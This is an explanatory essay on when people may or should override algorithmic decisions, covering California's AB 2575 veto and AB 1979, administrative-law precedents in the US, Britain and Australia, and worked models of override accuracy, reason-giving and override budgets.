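Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's Assembly Bill 2575 on September 30, 2026, after it had passed both houses of the legislature. The bill began with long disclosure requirements about hospitals' AI tools, but by the end it consisted of a liability rule and worker protections, according to its title in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

The April version of the California bill, analysed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would have barred employers from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" her overriding a clinical system or relying on it. It would have protected a nurse who followed a wrong alert as well as one who rejected a correct one. The federal bill's ban on punishment covers only overrides.

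AB 2575's liability clause would have limited the defenses available when injured patients sue. If software recommends a dangerous dose and a nurse gives it, the developer or the hospital might argue that the nurse's failure to catch the error was a "superseding cause", a later event that breaks the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. The clause would have barred that defense for anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. Defendants could still have argued that the nurse shared the blame or that the software did not cause the injury. The clause would have added to existing California law, which already prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously.

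Nurses' and labor groups supported the bill as a protection for people who correct computers' mistakes. In the California Nurses Association's *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, Sandy Reding, the union's president, argued that nurses catch errors every day before they reach patients, and that employers want machines to overrule nurses and nurses to keep quiet about it. The union also wanted to stop companies from scapegoating the worker who used the tool.

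A coalition of physicians, hospitals, insurers and technology groups told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that the bill would create "perverse liability incentives" and impair oversight of clinical quality. According to the California Hospital Association's bill tracker, the bill would have prohibited action against a worker who overrode a system "even when a patient is harmed".

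That description goes too far, at least for the April text, which preserved each worker's duty to meet the standard of care. A hospital could still have disciplined a nurse for poor care. But the bill sent workers' complaints to the state's Labor Commissioner, who would then have had to decide whether the care was poor. Suppose a nurse dismisses a sepsis alert, the patient gets worse and the hospital fires her. The commissioner could hardly decide whether the override was the sole reason for the firing without asking whether a competent nurse would have dismissed the alert.

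Newsom vetoed the bill on the ground that the Labor Commissioner would be deciding questions about clinical standards beyond the office's expertise, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), an essay by Azra Bihorac. The objection is serious, but it concerns who should enforce the right more than whether clinicians should have it. A later bill could send the clinical question to the nursing or medical board and leave the commissioner to decide whether the employer retaliated. Bihorac notes that Newsom's veto message did not discuss the liability clause, so his view of it is unknown. An earlier bill on clinical technology and workers' rights, the California Legislature's *AB 858* (2022), was also vetoed.

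Newsom signed AB 1979, which the nurses' union had also sponsored, on the same day. From January 1, 2027, the law requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed clinicians can still exercise independent judgment when a clinical system informs their care, according to Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*. It also bars AI from independently performing functions that require a license. Hospitals had opposed an earlier draft because they read it as a ban on AI in any activity involving professional judgment. They became neutral after the bill was amended, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1979* (2026).

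AB 1979 makes it hard to defend a system that no clinician can override. It is much less clear whether a hospital takes "reasonable steps" if it allows overrides but requires a doctor's agreement or marks nurses down for using them. Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills labor leaders had pushed. The two he vetoed would both have protected health care workers.

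### Can a right to override include a duty to give reasons?

A requirement to give reasons can in principle coexist with the freedom to override, because the person deciding still chooses the grounds. In Europe, a record of reasons may even help an employer, since a bank that can produce its analysts' explanations has evidence that they, rather than the score, made the decisions.

The U.S. Senate bill does not require clinicians to give written reasons, but it does not forbid employers to require them. A hospital could probably let a nurse act first and write a note later. Requiring her to finish a long form before treating the patient might breach the bill's requirement to allow timely overrides. A menu of approved reasons with no "other" option would conflict with the bill outright, since her own judgment is supposed to be enough to justify an override.

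The harder conflict is over who may read a person's reasons for an override. Those reasons are override data too, and they usually identify the person who gave them. EU banking rules require a bank to analyse each responsible person's record of overriding ratings, while the American bill would forbid a hospital from sharing the same kind of record about a nurse.

Reasons for overrides keep much of their value when nurses' names are removed. If nurses reject 200 sepsis alerts in three months and cite leukemia in 120 of them, the hospital can see that the model has a problem with leukemia. The bill expressly lets employers review how their systems perform. But pooled figures would not reveal that one nurse made most of the mistaken rejections, and the hospital might learn this only after a patient was hurt. On a night shift with three nurses, even pooled figures could identify someone.

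The bill doesn't define "sharing", so it could restrict what clinicians tell each other during ordinary care. Suppose a nurse writes in a patient's chart that she rejected a sepsis alert, and why, and her colleague on the next shift needs to read that note. The bill makes exceptions for informing the patient and for certain legal actions, but not for informing colleagues. Congress presumably doesn't intend to keep nurses from reading charts, so the bill needs a narrow definition of "sharing" or another exception.

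The exception for legal actions covers cases involving malpractice, negligence or "violation of any law". An insurer in UnitedHealth's position might argue that this excludes claims for breach of contract or of the duty of good faith, and so withhold records showing which coordinators departed from a prediction.

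## What does administrative law say about departing from a prior determination?

Public bodies departed from earlier decisions long before any of them used software. A labor board may reject its own hearing examiner's findings, a regulator may drop a policy, and a minister may refuse to accept a tribunal's ruling. Administrative law, which governs how public bodies decide and how courts review them, determines what a body must show when it departs from an earlier decision. The requirement ranges from very little to a standard most ministers could not meet.

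An official who rejects a score also departs from someone else's determination. How well the comparison holds depends on why the earlier determination carried legal weight.

### Rejecting a hearing examiner's findings

In the 1940s the Universal Camera Corporation fired an employee who had recently testified at a hearing of the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American labor law. The company said it had fired him over a quarrel with its personnel manager. A hearing examiner listened to the witnesses and sided with the company. The Board, working from the transcript, found that the firing was retaliation for his testimony.

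In *Universal Camera Corp. v. NLRB* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board may reject its examiner's findings without showing that they were clearly wrong. But the Board's own findings need substantial evidence in the record as a whole, and the examiner's report is part of that record. A federal appeals court had upheld the Board, seeing no practical way to count the examiner's disagreement against it without treating every such disagreement as an error. The Supreme Court required the appeals court to weigh the disagreement without treating it as an error in itself.

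Suppose two witnesses contradict each other about the firing and no document settles the matter. If the examiner and the Board both believe the employee, his testimony may be enough to support the Board's order. If the examiner watched him testify and thought he was lying, the same testimony may be too weak. So the Board doesn't have to meet any condition before departing from the examiner's finding, but departing makes its decision easier to overturn. Congress passed a milder law than the Attorney General's committee on administrative procedure had proposed. The committee's rule would have required agencies to give reasons and cite the record whenever they differed from an examiner on the facts.

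When the case went back, the appeal court reversed itself and ruled for the company. Later decisions excerpted on vLex, a legal database, quote its explanation that the most telling evidence may be what "the printed words do not preserve", such as a witness's manner. One judge, Jerome Frank, added that an examiner's view of whether a witness is truthful deserves special respect, but that the Board is freer to draw its own conclusions from facts the examiner accepted.

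A risk score is a conclusion of that second sort. A parole board that interviews a prisoner can judge whether he is telling the truth about his plans, which COMPAS does not do. On this reasoning, the official who met the person deserves more deference than the score. The approach to disagreement in *Universal Camera* still applies, however. A reviewer could put the score in the record and ask whether the official's evidence still looks strong enough when weighed against it.

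### Changing a policy

For years the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, had indicated that it would not treat a single passing expletive as indecent. It changed its position in 2004 and later found two Fox awards shows indecent because Cher and Nicole Richie had sworn on air. An appeals court wanted the FCC to explain why its reasons for the old policy no longer held, but the U.S. Supreme Court (2009) required less explanation in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*.

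An agency that changes its position must show that it knows it is doing so, that the law permits the new policy and that there are good reasons for it. It does not have to prove that these reasons are better than the old ones. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. The FCC passed this test, but in 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the agency's findings against the broadcasters because the agency had not given them fair notice.

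*Fox* concerns general policies, so it fits an agency that changes a cut-off or retires a model better than it fits an official who overrides one result. Suppose a parole board adopts a risk assessment instrument after finding that it predicts reoffending better than board members do, then drops it two years later because members dislike it. Under *Fox*, the board would have to address its earlier finding when explaining the change. A member who rejected one prisoner's score would not have to give such an explanation unless another rule required it.

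The Court also warned that an agency may not "simply disregard rules that are still on the books". Since *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954), American courts have held agencies to their own regulations. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that an algorithm's output should not bind an agency in the same way, because people would insist on favorable outputs and demand departures from unfavorable ones, and an agency could lose in court for correcting a mistaken score.

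### Binding tables for disability benefits

Carmen Campbell, a former hotel maid with a bad back, applied for federal disability benefits in 1979. People who could no longer do their old job qualified only if they could do no other work that existed in significant numbers in the national economy. Vocational experts used to testify about this at hearings, but critics complained that they treated similar claimants differently. In 1978 the government replaced much of their testimony with a table that directed a finding on whether suitable jobs existed, based on a claimant's physical capacity, age, education and work experience.

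The judge at Campbell's hearing found that she was 52, had a limited education and could do light work, so under the table she was not disabled. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler, Secretary of Health and Human Services v. Campbell* (1983) upheld this use of the table. The agency has to decide each claimant's abilities on evidence at a hearing, but it could settle the general question of which jobs exist for people with given abilities once, by regulation. It had good reason to do so, because it received about 2.3 million claims a year, more than a quarter of a million of which needed hearings.

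The table bound the judge only if it described the claimant accurately. The claimant could offer evidence of a limitation that the table ignored, or show that she belonged in a different row. This is a narrow cause requirement, because arguing that the table was wrong about the job market would not help her.

Campbell's case shows how little such an exception can help a claimant. She had no lawyer and spoke limited English, so she depended on the judge to look for facts that would take her outside the table. One doctor had written that she could return to "light-duty work". Another reported that she could lift no more than 10 pounds, while light work sometimes meant lifting 20. The judge dismissed the second report and never asked her how much she could lift, although she told him more than once that she could not lift things. If he had found her unable to do light work, the table would have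 entitled her to benefits. The agency later decided that she was disabled from January 1981, based on similar medical evidence and on emotional problems that the first hearing had not explored.

The disability table is the nearest of these precedents to a modern algorithm, and Haim describes it as a rudimentary one. But the Court relied on the public's opportunity to examine and challenge the table before it took effect, and Haim doubts that an agency could publish a complex model in comparable detail. The agency also used the table to settle a question about the economy, whereas using a model to predict whether Campbell herself could hold a job would settle the question that the Court reserved for a hearing.

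### Policies, guidance and tribunals in Britain

British courts worry that an official may follow a policy too closely. The British Oxygen company spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and applied for government grants toward them. The ministry had discretion to make grants for new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for any item under £25. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld the refusal. Lord Reid accepted that an authority with many applications may develop a policy so precise that it amounts to a rule, as long as it still listens to anyone with something new to say.

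Lawyers call this the rule against fettering discretion. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses the Australian scholar Yee-Fui Ng's view that people in Britain and Australia could use the rule to challenge officials who rely too heavily on technology, and that the United States has no equivalent. A council that ranks housing applicants by score could probably follow the score in nearly every case. But it would risk breaching the rule if its software offered six reasons for departing from the score and nobody was allowed to consider a seventh raised in an applicant's letter. The rule protects only discretion that the law has given to an official, so Parliament could make the score binding by statute.

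Guidance from a higher authority can carry more weight than a body's own policy. The government's code of practice for mental hospitals called for a doctor to review a secluded patient every four hours. Ashworth, a high-security hospital near Liverpool, adopted a policy of less frequent medical reviews when seclusion went on for days, and a patient challenged it. In *R (Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005), the House of Lords upheld the policy by three votes to two. Lord Bingham held that a hospital must consider the code with great care and may depart from it only for "cogent reasons". Ashworth had such reasons because the code covered mental hospitals in general and did not address the special problems of a high-security one.

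A hospital can meet this cause requirement for a whole class of patients. An emergency department might similarly reject a sepsis model's threshold for everyone on dialysis, because the developers tested it on few such patients. The comparison is weaker on authority, because ministers had to consult before issuing the code and lay it before Parliament. A model bought from a vendor has no such standing, and the usual reason to follow it would be evidence that it works.

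Ministers who want to override a tribunal face a much harder test. In 2005 the *Guardian* journalist Rob Evans asked to see letters from Prince Charles to government departments. The Upper Tribunal, which has the status of a court, ordered the release of many of them after a six-day hearing. The Attorney General then used a statutory power to block the release by certifying that he had reasonable grounds for a different opinion. In *R (Evans) v Attorney General* (2015), the UK Supreme Court quashed the certificate.

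The judges in the majority disagreed about what would have justified the override. Lord Neuberger and two colleagues thought the minister could not override the tribunal just because he weighed the same material differently. He would have needed something more, such as new facts or a serious flaw in its decision. Lord Mance and Lady Hale would have let him weigh the public interest differently if he had solid reasons, but would have required the clearest justification for rejecting the tribunal's findings of fact.

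Most of this reasoning does not transfer to algorithmic scores, because the judges were protecting the authority of courts against the government, and scores have no such authority. But override rules could borrow Lord Neuberger's distinction between having new information and reweighing the same material. A loan officer who knows about an applicant's savings has information the model lacked, while one who thinks the scorecard puts too much weight on job changes is reweighing information it already used. A lender could allow the first kind of override and refer the second kind of objection to whoever maintains the model.

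### Computer decisions in Australian law

Australian statutes deal with computers more directly. Under the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, the head of the department may arrange for a computer program to make decisions, and the law treats those decisions as the department head's own. Without such a provision, it can be unclear whether anyone has made a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax officer used a template to generate a letter that appeared to waive some of the interest a taxpayer owed. Two of the three federal judges held that there had been no decision, because nobody had reached a conclusion on the matter.

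A provision of this kind avoids the question of deference. If the computer's decision is already the official's own, there is no separate expert whose judgment she must respect, and the remaining question is when she may change her mind. Veterans' legislation lets officials substitute a new decision if they are satisfied that the computer's was incorrect. The Migration Act is more restrictive, allowing the immigration minister to replace certain computer decisions only with ones more favorable to the applicant. The minister therefore cannot use this power to take back a visa the computer has granted. If the computer was wrong to grant it, the government has to rely on its ordinary powers to cancel visas.

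Australian law can be demanding when it does require a minister to decide personally. *Tickner v Chapman* (1995) arose from a plan to build on land that Aboriginal women considered sacred. The minister had a duty to consider people's written representations but relied on a summary, which the judges held was not enough. Staff could help him find the facts and arguments, but he had to understand them and judge their worth himself. Pasquale would apply the same reasoning to a minister who signs a justification drafted by a language model.

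The two strands of law seem inconsistent. A minister who reads an AI summary and thinks about it for an hour may act unlawfully under one statute, while another statute lets a program decide without any human thought. Parliament's authorization makes it lawful to use the program, but does not show that the program's decisions are better considered than the minister's.

### The Arkansas home-care cases

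For about 17 years, nurses in Arkansas used their judgment and an assessment form to decide how many hours of home care Medicaid would pay for, commonly up to 56 a week. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services adopted an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people into tiers with a fixed number of hours each. According to a case summary by Midpage (2017), this left nurses no discretion over the hours. The people affected challenged how the state had made the change.

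Seven people with severe disabilities sued in January 2017, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. They alleged that the switch to the new method had cut care hours by an average of 43 percent, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. People described going without food, lying in soiled clothing and missing treatment. But the legal argument was about procedure. The department's public notice of the new rules had not mentioned the method, so the plaintiffs argued that the department had not lawfully adopted it.

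The Arkansas Supreme Court agreed in November 2017 that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed, and left a temporary order against the department in place. In May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm, which allocated care for about 8,000 people, until the department had properly adopted a rule, the Associated Press (2018) reported.

None of this restored the nurses' authority. An official at the federal Medicaid agency told the state that the agency would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department then readopted the algorithm through an emergency rule, which did not require public notice. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the state supreme court reversed him 5–2. According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019),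 issuing the emergency rule did not violate the express terms of Griffen's order.

*Ledgerwood* is therefore a precedent about how a state may introduce an algorithm. The courts did not decide whether the tiers were accurate, or whether a nurse should be able to add hours for a patient the tiers did not fit. A state that described the method properly in its notice could have removed the nurses' discretion without losing on this ground. That notice would at least have let patients and nurses object before the cuts took effect.

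### When software makes the rule

American federal agencies face a similar requirement. They must usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it, but they can issue guidance without doing so. Whether a document counts as a rule or guidance depends largely on whether it is binding, so an algorithm that officials must follow looks like a rule, while one they may freely reject looks like guidance.

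The law is less clear when an algorithm binds junior staff but not the agency as a whole. According to Haim, some courts treat something as a rule if it binds front-line officials. Others would accept it as guidance if senior officials can authorize departures or the affected person can contest it later. Nabavi-Noori (2022), in *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms*, proposes weighing several factors, including whom the guidance addresses and how people can challenge it inside the agency. Suppose a federal agency copied Orange County's juvenile detention policy, under which intake officers must accept the instrument's result unless a supervisor overrides it. The first group of courts would require the agency to take public comments, but the second probably would not.

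Haim concludes that an algorithm with a robust override scheme is not binding and does not need public comment. This gives agencies a reason to make overriding easy, much as the EU's rules on automated decisions do for lenders. But an agency can't know beforehand how often staff will override the algorithm. Haim also doubts that calling an algorithm advisory would change much if staff already rely on it.

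Software can also limit officials without recommending a result. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes eCAT, a program that examiners must use for initial decisions on disability claims. It takes them through screens and produces the official explanation that judges later read. If the screens have no place for a legally valid line of reasoning, it may never reach the record, and a judge will not know that the software kept it out.

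This is a real risk, but Talbert's main example of it is weak. The Social Security Administration changed eCAT so that examiners could no longer inadvertently use one of the rules in the disability table to direct a decision. That change may have made their decisions more faithful to the regulations. Showing that the software had changed the law would require a case in which an examiner had a valid reason to use the rule but could not.

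Immigration detention is a better example. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used a risk tool that could recommend releasing or detaining a person. According to Haim, ICE introduced the tool to reduce detention, but officers resisted and often overrode it. The agency wanted fewer overrides, and it got them by removing "release" from the possible recommendations, which made the tool harsher. Talbert cites an estimate that this change cut releases by half. An override rate can therefore fall because the algorithm was changed to agree with officers more often, even if officers are no more willing to follow it.

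Talbert would require public comment only for systems that officials must use in decisions about protected interests such as benefits or liberty, that close off lawful reasoning across many cases, and that shape the record courts review. Not every software update would need it. Some of the strictest limits on overriding might not meet this test. If a program lets an examiner write whatever she likes but requires a manager's approval for every override, it closes off no reasoning, even though it may determine most results.

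### Does deference to officials extend to algorithms?

In the cases above, courts respected an earlier determination because of how a person or institution had produced it. Algorithmic processes have only some of the qualities the courts relied on.

| Reason for respecting the first decision | Case | Does an algorithm qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| The decision-maker saw the witnesses | *Universal Camera* | No, though the official overriding it may have |
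| The public could challenge the rule beforehand | *Campbell* | Only if the agency published it and took comments |
| It settles a general question the same way for everyone | *Campbell* | Yes, if the question really is general |
| A public body issued it after a duty to consult | *Munjaz* | Only if the law imposed such a duty |
| An independent court heard both sides | *Evans* | No |

An examiner also gives reasons, which a reviewer can check against the evidence. A points table does this well, since anyone can see which facts added points. Models that learn patterns from data are harder to check because they often combine many facts in complicated ways (Strandburg 2019, *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*). *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, points out that engineers can still disclose how they designed such a model, what data they used and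 how often it erred in tests. Those disclosures may help a court decide whether an agency was reasonable to adopt the model, but they would not have helped Campbell find out why the model had classed her as fit for work.

An algorithm can offer much the same consistency and ease of correction as the table in *Campbell*. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, note that disability decisions differ markedly from one official to another, and that an agency may find it easier to correct one algorithm than to retrain many people. However, a mistake in the algorithm affects everyone in the same position until somebody notices it, whereas a careless examiner affects only her own cases.

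Expertise can still be a reason to defer to a model, but it is established differently. Courts generally presume that a labor board knows its field, without testing how often it is right. An agency can test a model on thousands of past cases instead of presuming its expertise, but it has to choose what counts as a right answer. *Machine Rulemaking* describes a hypothetical disability model that learns from officials' past decisions and matches them in the clearest cases. Its success would show that it agrees with those officials, so deferring to it would mean deferring to them, and they may have made the same mistake that the judge made about Campbell.

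Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows what can go wrong if courts defer to a decision without asking whether the reasons for deference apply. As Pasquale describes it, a language model will read hearing transcripts and other evidence and draft a recommended ruling, which the state hopes will cut the time per case from three hours to five minutes. A human referee signs or revises the ruling, and if the referee disagrees with the draft, the department investigates the discrepancy. On appeal, Nevada's courts cannot substitute their own judgment for the referee's. If the referee has only skimmed the draft, the courts may end up deferring to a program that read the transcript and documents but, like the Board in *Universal Camera*, never saw a witness.

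## When does overriding an accurate algorithm help?

Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays, so a statistical table predicts that he will go this Friday. But he has just broken his leg, and anyone who knows that should predict that he will stay home. The psychologist Paul Meehl used this case in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, his 1954 book comparing experts' forecasts with those of simple formulas. Private information is most useful in cases like this, where one fact missing from the table is enough to overturn the prediction.

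Meehl still thought that experts should be slow to overrule a formula. As Recht explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025), Meehl accepted that a clinician might notice oddities that no formula would catch, but he wanted proof that acting on them worked. If a clinician claimed to be surer this time, Meehl recommended checking how often that clinician had been right when he had felt surer before. If that record was worse than the formula's, Meehl advised ignoring the clinician.

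### Seeing too many broken legs

People often think they have found an exceptional fact that justifies overriding an algorithm when they have not. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes an experiment in which people had to identify past winners of a baseball award. The researchers told them that a simple rule, picking the player whose team finished higher, was right 70 percent of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less. Both groups averaged fewer than the 14 correct answers they would have got by always following it. Researchers had tried this kind of test in only a few settings, and the result may not apply to decisions such as parole.

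Dawes also tested exceptions in graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, where the psychology department planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a cut-off. He secretly sent the admissions committee any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have some special strength. The committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, another applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength, so the strength no longer looked like grounds for an exception once someone compared the applicants.

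An expert has even less chance of improving on a good formula if both have the same data. Recht shows that when a forecaster's score is an average over many cases, the best forecast for people with identical records depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them. If 30 percent of prisoners with a certain record reoffend, 30 percent is the best forecast for each of them. A parole board member who rates two of these prisoners differently must either know something that the record leaves out or be guessing.

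In direct comparisons, formulas outperform experts far more often than the reverse. Recht cites a 2000 review of 136 comparisons, by Grove and colleagues, in which formulas were substantially more accurate in 46 percent and experts in fewer than 6 percent. But these comparisons test experts and formulas separately. An expert who is less accurate than a formula overall could still improve on it by overriding it only where it is wrong.

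### The break-even point

Let B be the gain from a correct override, L the loss from a wrong one, and q the share of overrides that are correct. The average effect of an override is then

qB − (1 − q)L,

which is positive only if q is greater than L/(B + L). If the gain and the loss are equal, more than half of the overrides must be correct.

The required share can be much higher when a wrong override does more harm than a right one prevents. In the earlier example of drug alerts, a doctor who dismisses every alert is right 95 percent of the time. If missing a real warning is ten times as bad as changing an order needlessly, the break-even share is 10/11, or 91 percent, so dismissing every alert is better than obeying every alert. If it is 100 times as bad, the break-even share is 99 percent, and dismissing every alert does more harm than good.

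The break-even share also depends on the direction of the override. With the ten-to-one stakes, a doctor who changes an order when the software has raised no alert needs to be right only 9 percent of the time, because a correct change gains ten times as much as a wrong one loses. This is a good reason to set different conditions for each direction, as the Federal Housing Administration does for automated mortgage underwriting.

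Someone has to choose the values of B and L, and that choice can determine whether overriding appears to help. A lender that counts only its own profits will value the approval of a sound borrower less than the borrower does. Recht points out that doctors and judges often consider benefits to the individual that actuarial evaluations do not capture. An override that lowers measured accuracy could therefore be a good decision, but anyone who argues this should be able to say what the benefit was.

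### An example with 1,000 cases

An algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 800 right. A reviewer overrides 150 of them, and 60 of her overrides are correct. Those 60 fix mistakes, but the other 90 replace correct predictions with wrong ones, so the number of correct predictions falls to 770.

The reviewer has some useful information. The algorithm is wrong in one case in five, so if she had picked 150 cases to override at random, about 30 of her overrides would have been correct. She gets about 60 right, but she still makes the decisions worse overall because the other 90 or so replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

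Her evidence is too weak to improve on an algorithm this accurate. She overrides 30 percent of its mistakes and 11 percent of its correct answers, so whatever prompts her to override is less than three times as common among the mistakes as among the correct answers. The algorithm gives four correct answers for every mistake, so that ratio would have to exceed four for her overrides to fix more errors than they cause. For an algorithm that is right in 950 cases out of 1,000, it would have to exceed 19. Evidence such as a broken leg easily meets that standard, but a vague impression of someone's character probably does not.

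Now suppose the institution starts requiring written reasons, and the reviewer's overrides fall from 150 to 50. The effect depends on which overrides she gives up.

| Policy | Correct overrides | Wrong overrides | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0 | 0 | 800 |
| Free overriding | 60 | 90 | 770 |
| Reasons rule that mostly deters bad overrides | 40 | 10 | 830 |
| Reasons rule that deters good and bad equally | 20 | 30 | 790 |

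Both versions of the reasons rule do better than free overriding, but the one that deters good and bad overrides equally does worse than a complete ban. The rule does better than the algorithm alone only if it deters bad overrides so much more than good ones that the remaining good ones outnumber the bad. If the reviewer still makes 30 of her 60 good overrides, she must make fewer than 30 of her 90 bad ones. The override rate is 5 percent in both versions, so it can't be used to check whether she does.

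A rule requiring reasons for overrides can also make a good reviewer's results worse. Suppose that, without the rule, 90 of her 150 overrides had been correct, raising the number of correct decisions to 830. If the rule left her with 30 correct overrides and 20 wrong ones, the total would be only 810.

### Written reasons as a cost

A requirement to give written reasons can be modeled as a fixed amount of time and effort added to each override. The reviewer then overrides only if she expects the gain to outweigh that effort, so the requirement removes the overrides with the smallest perceived gain.

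Suppose a reviewer gains 1 point for correcting an algorithm's mistake and loses 1 point for overriding a correct decision. If she is 60 percent sure that an override is right, she expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. If she is 90 percent sure, she expects to gain 0.8. A requirement that takes effort equivalent to losing 0.4 points will stop her from making the first override but not the second.

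Suppose she was 60 percent sure of 100 of her overrides and 90 percent sure of the other 50. The requirement allows only those 50. If 40 of them are correct, the number of correct decisions rises to 830. Only 20 of the other 100 were then correct, so she was overconfident about both groups. The requirement still works because she was surer where she was more often right, which is all it depends on.

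It fails if her confidence does not track her accuracy. If she is right 40 percent of the time however sure she feels, 20 of the remaining 50 overrides are correct and the total number of correct decisions is 790, fewer than the algorithm achieves alone. If the overrides she felt surest about were her worst, with only 10 correct, the total is 770, and giving up 100 overrides and doing the extra writing has brought no improvement. An institution could find out how its staff's confidence relates to their accuracy by asking them to record how sure they are of each override and then checking the results, much as Meehl suggested.

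Giving a written reason also takes more effort when the reason is hard to put into words, even if it is a good one. A nurse can write "on dialysis" in a few seconds, but she may struggle to explain why a patient looks sicker than his numbers suggest. A stock phrase is equally quick to write whether the override is good or bad. Recht describes clinical judgments as decisions that clinicians cannot cleanly explain, and a reasons requirement will discourage overrides based on those judgments most.

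Losing an expert's judgment may do little harm when it rests on facts the formula already has. Dawes and colleagues report on studies that split experts' judgments into a part that a weighted sum of the recorded facts could reproduce and a consistent remainder that presumably reflected intuition. Only the first part was related to actual outcomes. But these studies concern how experts combine recorded facts, so they are weak evidence against trusting a nurse who has noticed something nobody recorded.

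The reviewer may also consider her own interests. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projections to avoid personal consequences if a forecast is wrong. A written reason for an override makes it easier to blame the reviewer later, so she might not override even when she is almost certain she is right. Her perceived gain from overriding would then be a poor guide to the patient's or borrower's gain, even if she judged the case perfectly.

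### Spending a limited number of overrides

An override budget changes how a reviewer chooses, because each override used now leaves one fewer for later. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker who has K overrides to use over T periods. In each period, two households need help and there is only one place. The default rule gives the place to the needier household, but the other might benefit more. The caseworker can use an override to give the place to the other household, and the gain is the difference between the two households' benefits.

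Her best strategy is to override only if the gain is at least as large as the value of saving that override for later periods. This threshold is lower when she has more overrides left or less time to use them. In the last period, any gain is enough because she can't use the override later.

Suppose a caseworker has one override to use over two periods. The expected gain from saving it is the chance of an opportunity in the second period multiplied by the average gain from an opportunity. If an opportunity arises half the time and the average gain is 10, the threshold is 5. The caseworker should use the override in the first period for a gain of 6 but not for a gain of 4.

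Rare large gains make it better to wait. Suppose every opportunity in one office is worth 10, while in another office nine in ten are worth 4 and one in ten is worth 64, which also averages 10. The threshold is 5 in both offices. In the first, the caseworker uses her override on the first opportunity, so she has a 50 percent chance of using it in the first period. In the second, the caseworker passes up the cases worth 4 and waits for one worth 64, so the chance is 5 percent.

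Pokharel and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated standard statistical distributions. In one pair of distributions with the same average benefit to a household, the threshold for overriding was 0.37 when very large benefits were less likely and 0.58 when they were more likely. A caseworker who saw a gain of 0.5 should therefore override in the first case and wait in the second. The researchers also proved that, for a broad group of distributions, making every gain ten times larger makes the threshold ten times larger too, so the size of the stakes alone does not change how often the caseworker overrides.

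The model's caseworker sees the exact gain in every case and never makes a wrong override, so a budget can only stop her from helping people. The model therefore does not show that a budget is a good idea. The argument for a budget depends on reviewers making mistakes, as in the 1,000-case example. If that reviewer had a budget of 50 overrides and used it on the ones she felt surest about, the number of correct decisions could again be anywhere from 770 to 830, depending on how well her confidence tracked her accuracy.

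### Homelessness placements in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared their model with records of homelessness services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which is scarcer and more intensive. The caseworkers had no algorithm or written formula to follow, so the researchers inferred a default by training a short decision tree on 34 facts about each household, such as income, disability and number of children. They counted a placement as an override if it differed from the tree's prediction, and about 21 percent of placements did.

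Overrides varied with vacancies in transitional housing. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, caseworkers had 19 percent lower odds of sending a household to shelter after the tree had predicted transitional housing. The odds of the opposite override were 10 percent higher, although that estimate was not statistically significant at the usual level. Overrides were also more common on Mondays than on other weekdays, and more common in October, when the federal fiscal year starts, than in November, December or June.

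These patterns fit the model, but they also fit simpler explanations. The paper reports no formal cap on overrides in St. Louis. The scarce resource there was housing, and caseworkers used more of it when more was available, as one would expect. Monday's cases may also have been unusual because some households had waited through the weekend. The researchers tested whether vacancies mattered more as the fiscal year went on, as they might if caseworkers were managing an annual budget, and found no evidence that they did. They concluded that the data cannot separate budgeting from explanations based on the calendar.

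The records also provide only limited evidence about the quality of overrides. Some of the 21 percent may be errors by the decision tree, since a more flexible model reduced the figure to 19 percent. The researchers could only estimate how much each household gained. Households that caseworkers moved up to transitional housing had higher estimated gains than randomly chosen households with the same prediction, but those they moved down to shelter did not differ significantly from their comparison group.

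### Budgets compared with reasons

A budget limits the number of overrides, whereas a reasons requirement only makes each one take more effort. The difference matters most when an algorithm gets worse. Recht notes that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years. If the algorithm in the example slipped from 800 correct predictions to 600, a reviewer with a budget of 50 could raise the total to 650 at most, even if she never made a mistake. Under a reasons requirement, she could correct as many errors as she was willing to write about, and the rising number of overrides would be a sign to the institution that something was wrong.

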